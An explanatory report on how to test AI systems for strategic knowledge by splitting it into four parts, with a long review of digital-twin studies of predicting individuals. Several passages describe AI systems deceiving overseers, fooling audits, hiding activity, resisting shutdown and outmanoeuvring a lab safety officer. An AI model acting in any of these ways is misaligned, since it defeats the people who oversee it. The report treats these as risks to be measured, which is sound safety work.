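# Measuring strategic knowledge in AI systems by its component abilities

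## What strategic knowledge is and why to test for it

Strategic knowledge is knowledge of people, institutions and one's own situation that helps an agent gain influence or get its way against resistance. Experienced lobbyists have a lot of it. It matters for AI safety because a system with enough strategic knowledge might deceive or outmanoeuvre the people whose job is to control it. Some researchers have therefore proposed domain-restricted systems, which would be very capable in one technical field but know little outside it. Anyone who builds or approves such a system needs a way to find out what it knows about people.

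One approach splits strategic knowledge into four parts and tests each separately. The parts are predicting individuals, mapping organizations, finding leverage points (the people, rules or moments where a small action greatly changes the outcome) and self-location (knowing which system one is, and one's place and time in the world). This split is provisional, not an established standard, and a different one might work better.

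Suppose a company wants to install a materials-science model in a battery laboratory and let it work with little supervision. The company argues that this is safe because the model has knowledge of chemistry but not of people, so it could not talk a technician into anything. An auditor asks how anyone would check. The company can produce high scores on questions about alloys and electrolytes, but those only support the claim that the model has knowledge of chemistry. The company also needs evidence that the model lacks knowledge of people, and it is far from obvious what questions would test for that.

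*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims that developers make when they argue that a system is safe. The claim that a model lacks strategic knowledge fits its "knowledge-limited" class, in which the model cannot access or infer information beyond its authorised or trained domain. The condition on inference is the harder one to meet. A model that had never read about office politics would still fail it if the model could work out from a month of laboratory emails who really approves purchases.

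*MatVerse* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model made by training Intern-S2-Preview on about 150,000 materials-science examples. Intern-S2-Preview is a scientific model that was itself developed from the general language model Qwen3.5. The training raised accuracy on MatSciBench, a set of 1,340 materials problems, from 58.45% to 63.59%, and was not meant to remove any knowledge. Zhu and colleagues present the general abilities that MatVerse inherits as an advantage. They do not claim that the model is ignorant of people, and all three benchmarks they ran concern materials. A company that claimed such ignorance for a model developed this way would have to explain how it came about.

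Narrower models are easier to vouch for. *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (2026) describes CrystaLLM, a language model designed only for the file format in which crystallographers record crystal structures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, as an example of a system that is easy to control because it has neither autonomy nor breadth. But neither program is suited to reading the literature and planning a year of experiments. Domain restriction is meant to produce something in between, with a scientist's range but very little of a scientist's understanding of colleagues.

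### Where the wish comes from

Ramana Kumar, of the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for AI systems without human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns that represents human preferences, approval or other aspects of human thought and behaviour. Most safety research at the time aimed to give systems these models so that they could learn what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on building systems without them.

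Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument is about audits. Imagine that engineers ask an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, to design the mass transit network of a new city. They run it in isolation on data from invented cities, and must decide whether to build from its designs, which look sensible and come with supporting metrics. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system could not have aimed to make it look good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, some of the design's appeal may come from that model, and the engineers cannot tell how much, because the system is modelling their own judgement. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the outputs and the auditing process (how much one reveals about the other) has increased, making the audit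 less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the material. They concede that the problem remains even when the system knows nothing about people. If auditors reject flawed designs and engineers keep adjusting the system until one passes, the process still favours designs that fool auditors. They think this pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not within the system's search for an answer.

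The second argument is that a system hiding its activity, or looking for a security loophole its operators had missed, would do far better with a good psychological model of those operators. Kumar and Garrabrant add that accurate modelling of people lies close to manipulation "in design space", so a small mistake by the builders could turn one into the other.

More generally, they argue that any first attempt at an advanced system may contain errors, and that errors involving information about human preferences seem worse. Their toy example is a system that, because of a mistake, pursues some objective without limit and with the sign reversed. The result is bad if the objective is about solving puzzles, but it could be the worst possible outcome if the objective is about what humans value. A system that cares about human values also gives outsiders something to threaten.

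These arguments depend on the system being ignorant of different things. The audit argument fails if a system knows what reviewers of transit plans like to see, even if it has no idea how a city council works. The manipulation argument requires much broader ignorance, including of individuals, security routines, and an organization's habits. "Knows little about people" therefore combines several requirements, which is a reason to separate them before testing.

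The idea had a predecessor in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). The genie is an AI that its designers have kept from modelling minds, including its own, in more detail than an approved list of models permits. One of the entry's requirements is a harder version of the auditor's problem. The designers need a reliable way to tell every time the AI tries to model a human, even when it does so while modelling something else that humans affect.

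Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the wish into a training proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to make sure that it is not thinking about anything else. Such a model might fold proteins or develop nanotechnology, with large economic benefits, and be much less able to trick people. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still calls it unclear how much unique practical value this kind of inspection offers, so for now much of the checking has to rely on tests of behaviour.

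### Objections to building systems that do not know people

The most common objection is that such a system would not be very useful. Kumar and Garrabrant raise it themselves, asking how a system that has mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would lead to a better future. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that developers would give up so much usefulness for safety. Hubinger objects more specifically that STEM AI could not help with alignment research, since its safety depends on its not thinking about people or about aligning AI systems with them. It could speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without improving our understanding of how to control such AI. Hubinger also points out that a model which stays inside its sandbox could still create other models that look outside it.

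Another objection is that tasks contain information about the people who set them. A transit network is for passengers, so its specification includes facts about when people travel and how far they will walk. Even a collection of abstract puzzles reveals something about how the people who wrote it think. Any system that does useful work will therefore probably have some knowledge of people, and a test will have to report how much.

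Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, made a different point when debating the question with Garrabrant in February 2021. A developer can reward a system for its answers alone, or can also have people judge how it reached them. Judging the reasoning can catch a system that gets right answers in an alarming way. But these judgements contain a lot of information about the judges, so a system that learns to satisfy them will learn about people. Keeping a system ignorant of people therefore means giving up human oversight of its reasoning. Shah guessed, with an admittedly invented number, that judging the reasoning of a physics system might increase the human information in its training tenfold. For a marketing system, the increase would be about 1%, since marketing is already about people.

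Garrabrant accepted that each path has its own risks, and by then had a better reason for wanting systems without human models than any in the original essay. An overseer may be able to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but it looks much harder to distinguish a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. A ban on thinking about people at all might therefore be enforceable even if a ban on manipulation is not. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought that avoiding human models was unlikely to succeed, but that it deserved some encouragement because steering AI towards physics and engineering is better than steering it towards sales. Shah also expected the protection to be temporary, because a system far more intelligent than humans, if it had goals of its own, would have reason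 to learn about the people around it and could do so quickly.

Garrabrant's argument seems the stronger one for moderately capable systems, but it assumes that an outside observer can distinguish a system's knowledge of physics from its knowledge of people. If no test can do this, the advantage disappears. Developers who filter their training data have the same problem, because they need a test to learn whether the filter worked. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers do not yet understand which types of capability such filtering works for.

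### A model used in planning

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) carefully defines a property closely related to strategic knowledge, called strategic awareness, which can guide what a test should look for. The definition applies to agentic planners, which are systems that use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Such a planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough standard, the system could say about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would plan with the same models it used to answer.

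AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, lacks strategic knowledge because it models only the game. A language model could lack it for another reason: it might understand very well how people respond to threats but never use that understanding to choose an action. Carlsmith says explicitly that having the understanding is not enough. Correct answers in a quiz therefore show that a system has access to the facts, but not whether it uses them when it plans.

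Carlsmith cites an older notion from Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, which puts more weight on the system's grasp of itself as an AI, running on a computer, surrounded by programmers whose behaviour it can model. The entry treats this awareness as a threshold, because once a system represents the fact that it can take no further actions after a shutdown, it can be expected to start reasoning about how to prevent one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which examines research on scheming by AI systems, separates third-party from first-party understanding. Only first-party understanding is self-location. A model may know how laboratories evaluate language models in general and still not act on the possibility that it is under evaluation now. Work on measuring self-location is unfinished, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for better definitions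 of situational awareness, the usual name for this cluster of abilities, and for ways to turn its different types into tasks and scores.

### How it differs from technical hazard knowledge

Technical hazard knowledge is scientific or engineering knowledge that can serve harmful as well as useful ends, such as how a pathogen spreads. It is much easier to test than strategic knowledge, because testers can list the topics and experts agree on most of the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) turned knowledge related to biological threats into a blocklist of terms and a trained classifier, and used public benchmarks to see what a model had failed to learn. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such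 hazards fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. That drop may seem small, but its meaning is clear. An equivalent question about people is harder to write. Who can stop a permit in a given ministry depends on the ministry, the month and who is on leave, and two experienced officials may disagree. The understanding needed to answer also makes someone a considerate colleague or a good teacher, so no blocklist could separate the harmful knowledge from the useful. The difference between the two kinds of knowledge is one of degree, since much biology is also both useful and dangerous, and some strategic material can be listed. Chen and colleagues, for example, suggest filtering out papers that describe how AI systems could scheme or deceive.

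### The terms, and the question they lead to

For testing purposes, knowledge is information that a system can draw on. A capability is something the system can reliably do with its knowledge under stated conditions, including which tools and how much time it has. A model may show one without the other, for example by reciting the principles of negotiation but negotiating badly, or by negotiating well but being unable to state any principle. A sub-capability is one component of strategic knowledge that is narrow enough to test by itself. The tests of the four components mostly measure what a system can do. Integrated competence is the ability to combine several sub-capabilities to reach a goal in a changing situation with other actors.

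In the battery laboratory, predicting individuals would mean forecasting how the safety officer will answer a request late on a Friday. Mapping organizations would mean working out who approves extra furnace time, both officially and in practice. The leverage point might be a single signature, or a funding deadline after which nobody will want to argue. For the system on the laboratory's server, self-location would include recognizing that it is the one the memo proposes to replace, and that this morning's odd questions come from an auditor. A system with integrated competence could combine these abilities to get its furnace time over the officer's objection, then adjust when the officer calls a colleague for advice.

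Published lists of dangerous capabilities already include abilities close to several of these components, which gives the tester a starting point. It is still uncertain whether separate scores on the four components, combined by some rule into one verdict, can reveal whether a system has the integrated competence that makes strategic knowledge dangerous. Low scores would have to mean that the system lacks this competence, not just that the tests missed it. The auditor has asked the company to rule out a harmful capability, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that current tests are not yet sufficient to do so.

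## From lists of dangerous abilities to tests

Researchers, companies and regulators have published lists of dangerous AI abilities since 2014. Nobody wrote these lists as a breakdown of strategic knowledge, and they have gaps.

### What the lists contain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an early list of the abilities an AI would need to take control of the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) gives his six "cognitive superpowers" as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an AI would use strategizing to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to win support and escape human control. In the summary in *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), strategizing includes forecasting as well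 as planning, and social manipulation includes psychological modelling as well as manipulation. Each of these two superpowers therefore combines understanding something with acting on it, which is awkward for a tester who wants to know only whether a system understands people.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) is for developers who must decide whether a model is safe to train or release. Its table lists nine dangerous capabilities, five of which are relevant to strategic knowledge. Deception includes predicting accurately how a lie will affect a person. Persuasion and manipulation covers shaping people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise would not. Political strategy is the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and use political influence. Long-horizon planning includes adapting a plan when an adversary interferes. Situational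 awareness includes a model's knowledge that it is a model and its knowledge of whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use.

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code names 14 model capabilities as possible sources of risk and says there may be others. Three are relevant here: capabilities to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive"; "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising"; and self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to know whether it is being evaluated. The second is hard to test because it groups several abilities together. A model might forecast elections well but be hopeless at planning a campaign, and a single score would hide the difference. The Code does list propensities separately,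 so it distinguishes the ability to manipulate people from the tendency to do so.

Newer lists are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. One is theory of mind, the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. Of all the capabilities on these lists, it is the closest to predicting individuals, because it concerns only understanding. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses eight properties and divides situational awareness into self-knowledge, inference and action. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers harmful manipulation and has added a level for "stealth and situational awareness".

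A company's list of dangerous abilities can also depend on how it chooses to manage each risk. Persuasion was one of four tracked risk categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed it. The company would instead handle persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. An auditor should therefore not take the removal as evidence that models had become worse at persuasion. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

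Set against the four components, the lists compare as follows. "Partly" marks an entry that mixes the component with something else.

| List | Predicting individuals | Mapping organizations | Finding leverage points | Self-location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | Partly: social manipulation | No entry | Partly: strategizing | No entry |
| Shevlane and colleagues | Partly: deception, persuasion | Partly: political strategy | Partly: political strategy, long-horizon planning | Situational awareness |
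| European Commission | Partly: manipulating, persuading or deceiving | No entry | Partly: planning, forecasting or strategising | Self-reasoning |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Theory of mind | No entry | Partly: agentic capabilities | Situational awareness |
| Google | Partly: harmful manipulation | No entry | No entry | Partly: stealth and situational awareness |
| Uuk and colleagues | Partly: persuasion, strategic deception | No entry | No entry | Situational awareness |

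None of the six lists has a separate entry for understanding institutions. Political strategy comes nearest, since it involves several actors and a rich social context, but a model could learn a lot about international negotiations without learning how a purchasing department works. Elsewhere, knowledge of organizations falls under other entries. Shevlane and colleagues put knowing who has administrative access to a model under situational awareness, although this is a fact about the company that runs the model. The European Commission's definition of harmful manipulation includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers", which requires finding out who they are.

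These lists probably omit the ability to map an organization because they are meant to catch harms, and knowing who reports to whom does no harm by itself. But a company could test its model on every capability in the EU's appendix and never learn whether the model has this ability.

### From a concept to a score

Even a well-described entry is some distance from a test. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier worked on this problem in 2001, when they argued that their discipline paid too little attention to whether its measurements matched its concepts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt their framework to AI. It has four levels:

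1. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word, including meanings that conflict.
2. The systematized concept is a precise definition, which also says what an observer would see if the thing were present.
3. The instrument is the task together with the rules for scoring it.
4. The measurements are the numbers that come out.

A regulator has to add a threshold to turn the score into a decision. *Operationalization* here means all the steps from the concept to the score, though Wallach and colleagues use the word only for the step from definition to instrument. Something can go wrong between any two levels, and *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes validity problems as "slippage" between them.

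Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models produce stereotypes. Both start from a broad definition and then rely on crowdworkers, who must decide for themselves whether a true generalization counts as a stereotype. Two careful workers could disagree, which would make it unclear what the score measures. Writing the definition down separately from the test also lets more people debate it. The safety officer in the battery laboratory, for example, may be unable to read evaluation code but could tell a tester a lot about how people get around safety officers.

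### Political strategy, step by step

Shevlane and colleagues suggest that one sign of skill in political strategy might be a high score in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations. They offer this as an illustration, not a finished test, but it is worth examining because forecasting is one of the few social abilities that testers can score objectively.

In ordinary use, people credit diplomats and party whips with political skill, but also a nurse who manages to avoid every Christmas shift. The definition narrows this to modelling other people, planning, and gaining and using influence among several actors. It excludes reputation and owed favours, which give successful politicians much of their influence, because neither is a matter of modelling or planning.

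Turning the definition into a task loses more of it. Shevlane and colleagues want tests that are safe to run, cover a wide range of difficulty and, where possible, produce a number. Forecasting questions have the advantages that nobody is manipulated, events settle the answers, and the outcome of next month's vote cannot have been in the training data. But they leave out planning and influence, and test only the part of modelling other people that shows in dated public events. A competition can include a question about whether two governments will sign a treaty by 30 June, but hardly one about whether a minister has quietly lost control of the ministry, because nobody could agree on the answer in time to award the points.

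Forecasting competitions often use the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The average over many questions is a fair measure of accuracy, but it doesn't show how the forecaster reached the answers. A forecaster who knows every member of a committee can easily get the same score as one who knows only that 17 of the last 20 such bills passed.

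This is a serious problem for testing a domain-restricted system. A model that is good at statistics but ignorant of people might do well, while a model that understands people well might do badly because it has not seen recent news. The tester could supply the news, but the score would then depend partly on how well the model searches and summarizes.

Setting the threshold is the least developed step. The paper uses the phrase "score highly" without giving a number or saying how good a forecaster has to be before it could win political influence. Google, for example, sets thresholds for other abilities by tracing the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It defines a critical level as the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need for one of those paths. It also sets an earlier alert threshold to warn if a model might reach the critical level before the next full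 assessment. A model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as an acceptable risk, so this judgment depends on the levels being set correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even agreed thresholds may be hard to apply, because capabilities can interact in ways that nobody yet understands well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists defining "clear, operationalizable red lines" as work to be done.

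A threshold for strategic knowledge also depends on who is resisting. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom's superpowers count as super only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. The model in the battery laboratory would only have to outmanoeuvre one safety officer, who might be busy, so no single forecasting score could serve as the threshold for both cases.

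### Forecasting an event and causing it

The largest loss comes from testing forecasting instead of influence. Imagine a council that is evenly split on a new road, with one undecided member who is equally likely to vote either way. The best possible forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25, and a forecaster who has never heard of the council can give the same answer. Yet a lobbyist who knows which member is undecided, and what that member wants, can probably decide the vote. If the council were certain to approve the road by 40 votes to 3, any informed forecaster would score almost perfectly, but the lobbyist could not change the result. On single questions like these, the score gives the least credit for knowledge where it would be most useful to someone seeking influence.

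A forecaster estimates P(*Y*), the probability that an event *Y* will happen. Someone who wants to bring *Y* about needs P(*Y* | do(*a*)), the probability of *Y* if they take action *a*, for each action open to them. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes making something happen from seeing it happen. For example, a forecaster may have noticed that bills usually pass when their sponsor has booked a room for the party, but booking the room would not help the bill pass. In the council example, P(*Y*) is 0.5. If promising the undecided member a bus route would raise it to 0.9, the promise would add 0.4 to the lobbyist's chance of success, but a forecasting question tests only the estimate of 0.5.

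Someone also has to make the promise convincingly and at the right moment, and respond when the other side offers two bus routes. A model that cannot do this might still advise a person who can. Shevlane and colleagues note that people or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks.

Testers could try to close the gap with conditional questions, such as how likely the road is to win approval if its supporters move the route away from the school. Only one branch happens, so testers cannot score the forecast for the other. Even the observed outcome may mislead, because the supporters may have moved the route when they sensed they were losing. In a simulated council, testers can run both branches from the same starting point and compare them, but the score is only as reliable as the simulation.

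Forecasting scores are still some evidence of a model's ability to steer social events, because predicting what people will do if one acts draws on much the same knowledge as predicting what they will do anyway. If a model had all the relevant information and still could not predict such events better than chance, that would be some reason to doubt that it could steer them. But plenty of people who get their way at work would do badly on questions about foreign elections. A low forecasting score is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, which is what the company in the battery example needs a low score to show.

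### Four kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Political strategy has no agreed true score to check a new test against, so testers have to collect indirect evidence. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of such evidence, and four are especially useful here.

A test has *content validity* if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. The forecasting test doesn't, because it leaves out planning and influence. Adding a planning task would help, but the tester would then have to decide how to combine the two scores. Summing them implies that excellent forecasting can make up for being unable to plan.

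A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with those from validated tests of the same or a similar ability. Few such tests exist for political strategy. A partial substitute might be "Make-me-say", a game from Google DeepMind that Shevlane and colleagues describe, in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The game measures influence directly, but only over one person and about something unimportant. If the models that forecast politics best also tended to win this game, there would be somewhat more reason to trust the forecasting test.

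A test has *discriminant validity* if its scores do not simply track measures of something different. Wallach and colleagues mention mathematics benchmarks on which results correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning. To check a test of political forecasting, a tester could ask the same models to forecast rainfall. If the same models did well on both, the political test would probably be measuring a general skill with probabilities. Of the four kinds of validity, this one matters most for domain restriction, because a company that says its model understands chemistry but not politics needs a test that can distinguish the two. How far a model can have one kind of understanding without the other is an open question. *Superintelligence 8* suggests research into whether an agent can be good at predicting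 economies but not astronomical events.

*Predictive validity* means that the scores predict something outside the test that should be related to the ability. A tester might check whether models with better forecasting scores win more concessions in supervised negotiations with volunteers. If they don't, there is little reason to set a threshold on the forecasting score.

Evidence that a test is valid for one use does not automatically carry over to another. Wallach and colleagues insist that testers check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. For example, good evidence that high scorers have political skill would not establish that low scorers lack it. Developers can also make a test less informative by training towards it, and Shevlane and colleagues warn that this produces models that are only superficially safer. If a company kept filtering its training data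 until the model failed at political forecasting, it might have removed the model's knowledge of the news but not its understanding of people.

The European Commission also requires external validity, which means that results in the test environment are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it. Forecasting questions concern real events, which makes them a realistic test of forecasting but not of other abilities. Tests that come closer to measuring influence usually take place in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of capabilities and tendencies relevant to loss of control, covering models available up to mid-2025, and found none with high external validity. Their verdicts can also depend a lot on the scoring. Their verdict on situational awareness was "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have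 made it "weakly plausible".

Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. Strategic knowledge is an example, because the most realistic test of whether a system can gain influence over an organization would be to let it try.

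## Predicting individuals

Predicting individuals means forecasting what a particular person will answer, choose or do. As with political forecasts, testers can score these predictions without letting a model influence anybody. Most of the evidence comes from social scientists and market researchers who want to know whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. They build "digital twins", which are language models given enough information about one real person to answer questions as that person would. An auditor of a domain-restricted system needs the same measurement of accuracy as a market researcher, but hopes for a low score rather than a high one.

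### The standard test

Researchers collect information about a person through an interview or a long survey. They give this material to a language model and ask it to predict how the person would answer questions that the material does not include. The score depends on how often, or how closely, the model's answers match the person's.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on social issues. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. For each participant, the researchers put the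 full interview transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and gave it the same questions and games.

The second round is necessary because people do not always give the same answer twice, and it would be unfair to mark a model down for missing an answer that the person would not repeat. *Normalized accuracy* corrects for this:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats

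If a person answers the same questions twice and repeats 80% of their answers, and the model matches 68%, the score is 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. A score of 1 means the model matches the person's answers as often as the person repeats them.

On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues reported a score of 0.85, which is the model's raw accuracy of 68.85% divided by a human consistency of 81.25%. Most of that score did not require detailed knowledge of the individual. The model scored 0.71 when it received only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology, so the two-hour interview added 0.14. Random guessing would match 27% of the answers and score about 0.33.

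In a later version of the paper, the researchers replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Accuracy from interviews was 69.4%, almost the same as before. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised it by about three percentage points. The answers to about one in ten survey questions appeared explicitly in the transcripts, and the answers to about four in ten could reasonably be inferred from them. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This inference concerns the person's circumstances, but a strategist would also need to know how the person behaves when something is at stake.

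The economic games come closer to that. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone who has no say. In others, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the result also depends on what another player does. The later version puts every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guesses were off by 0.39 on average, and predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. Predictions from interviews were also off by 0.28, not significantly different from the 0.27 for predictions from demographics. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds, so there was some room for better predictions, but not a lot.

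A two-hour life-story interview therefore did not measurably improve the model's predictions of what someone would do with money. Park and colleagues attribute this to "hyper-rationality", meaning that the simulated players choose closer to the highest-earning option than real people do. They also suggest that interviews may reveal the values people profess without showing how well people keep to them when money and reputation are at stake. This would only partly reassure the auditor in the battery laboratory, because a system on the laboratory's server would have records of behaviour rather than interviews. Park and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from records of their everyday computer use.

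### Why a high score can mislead

Normalized accuracy adjusts for people's inconsistency but not for their similarity. Suppose 100 technicians rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to skip a safety check when a job is late. Half answer 2 and half answer 4. Researchers often calculate accuracy on such scales by dividing the error by the width of the scale, here 6, and subtracting the result from 1. A model that predicts 3 for everybody is always off by one, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If the technicians' own consistency, on the same measure, is 0.90, the model's normalized accuracy is 0.93. But the model makes the same prediction for every technician, so it can't help anyone identify which ones would skip the check.

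Two other measures expose the problem. The *gain over the item average* compares the model with a predictor that uses no information about the person. For each question, or item, the tester works out the average answer of the other participants and uses it as the prediction. Where the answers are categories, the most common answer does the same job. Then:

gain = model's accuracy − accuracy of the item average

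In the technician example, the gain is zero.

The *correlation across people for a single item* shows whether the model can tell people apart. For one question, the tester correlates the model's predictions with all the participants' real answers. The correlation is near 1 if the model predicts higher answers for the people who gave higher answers, and near 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the real answers. If a model predicts 3 for every technician, the correlation is undefined because the predictions don't vary, and testers count it as 0.

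A high correlation across questions for a single person is much easier to achieve, because a model only needs to have learned that nearly everyone agrees with some statements more than with others. On the personality questionnaire, for example, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 for predictions from demographics alone, even though the average error was no smaller than if the model had predicted the sample average for everyone.

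### Two verdicts on the same twins

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public data set for tests of this kind. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics, which took each person nearly two and a half hours over several weeks. They held back 88 questions, from classic experiments on biased judgment and a pricing exercise, and had each participant's digital twin predict the answers. The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, against a human consistency of 81.72%, which gives a normalized accuracy of 0.88. However, random guessing scored 59.17%, because the accuracy formula gives partial credit for near misses. The twins closed only about 56% of the gap between random guessing and human consistency.

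Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same participants back for 19 new studies. These had 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The researchers varied how much the model knew about each person:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
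| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The long history did not significantly improve accuracy over the demographic facts. It did help the model rank people, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Accuracy and correlation can diverge sharply on a single question. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full history raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, which means the model became much better at predicting who felt less in control than others. Accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, so the model was hardly better at predicting each person's answer.

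The twins' answers also varied less than the real participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so accuracy measured on a laboratory's scientists might not hold for its cleaners.

Toubia's team had reported a promising result and Peng's a poor one, with the same participants and similar twins. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) attribute the difference to the choice of score. Predictions close to the average answer score well on accuracy, but that closeness does not raise a correlation across people. When they reconstructed the evaluation in *Twin-2K-500*, the item average reached 92.6% of human consistency and the twins 89.0%. The item average also did better in three other data sets, including the new studies by Peng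 and colleagues and an American election survey. Across the four, it beat the model by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100.

The gain subtracts the item average because it is meant to isolate knowledge of the individual. This comparison is arguably unfair to the twins, since the tester computes the average from other people's answers to the same question, which the model never saw. A model that comes within three points of the average without those answers has learned a great deal about people in general. That is a good argument for the model's usefulness, which the gain is not meant to measure.

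An auditor should care about both kinds of knowledge. With no personal information, the model in the table scored 0.734, far above random answers, because of its knowledge of people in general. A system with that knowledge could make decent guesses about most technicians without being able to tell one from another. To show that its model lacks knowledge of people, a company would therefore have to show both a gain of zero and that the model does badly at predicting the average.

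### How much there is to predict

If most of what distinguishes people's answers were noise, the twins could hardly do better. Ahn and colleagues checked this using the questions that the *Twin-2K-500* participants had answered twice. They split each answer into parts:

answer = item average + stable deviation + noise

The stable deviation is the part of a person's difference from the average that appears both times. It accounted for 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations, and noise accounted for the remaining 38.8%. Of the stable 61.2%, 6.4 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and 54.8 points were specific to the question. In the laboratory, a technician who is strict about everything would show the general tendency, while one who is strict about gas cylinders but relaxed about paperwork would show the question-specific part.

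The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of that part, so people are much more predictable than these twins' results suggest. A system with a record of how the safety officer handled the same request last month might predict the next reply quite well, even if it had failed every test based on general questionnaires.

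Given the same survey histories, an ordinary statistical model explained 15.35% of the variance in people's deviations, while the language model explained 5.28%. The statistical model had the advantage of having learned from other participants' answers to each question. Still, the result suggests that a twin can score low because it uses the evidence poorly, and not only because it has too little.

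### Better histories, and where the studies disagree

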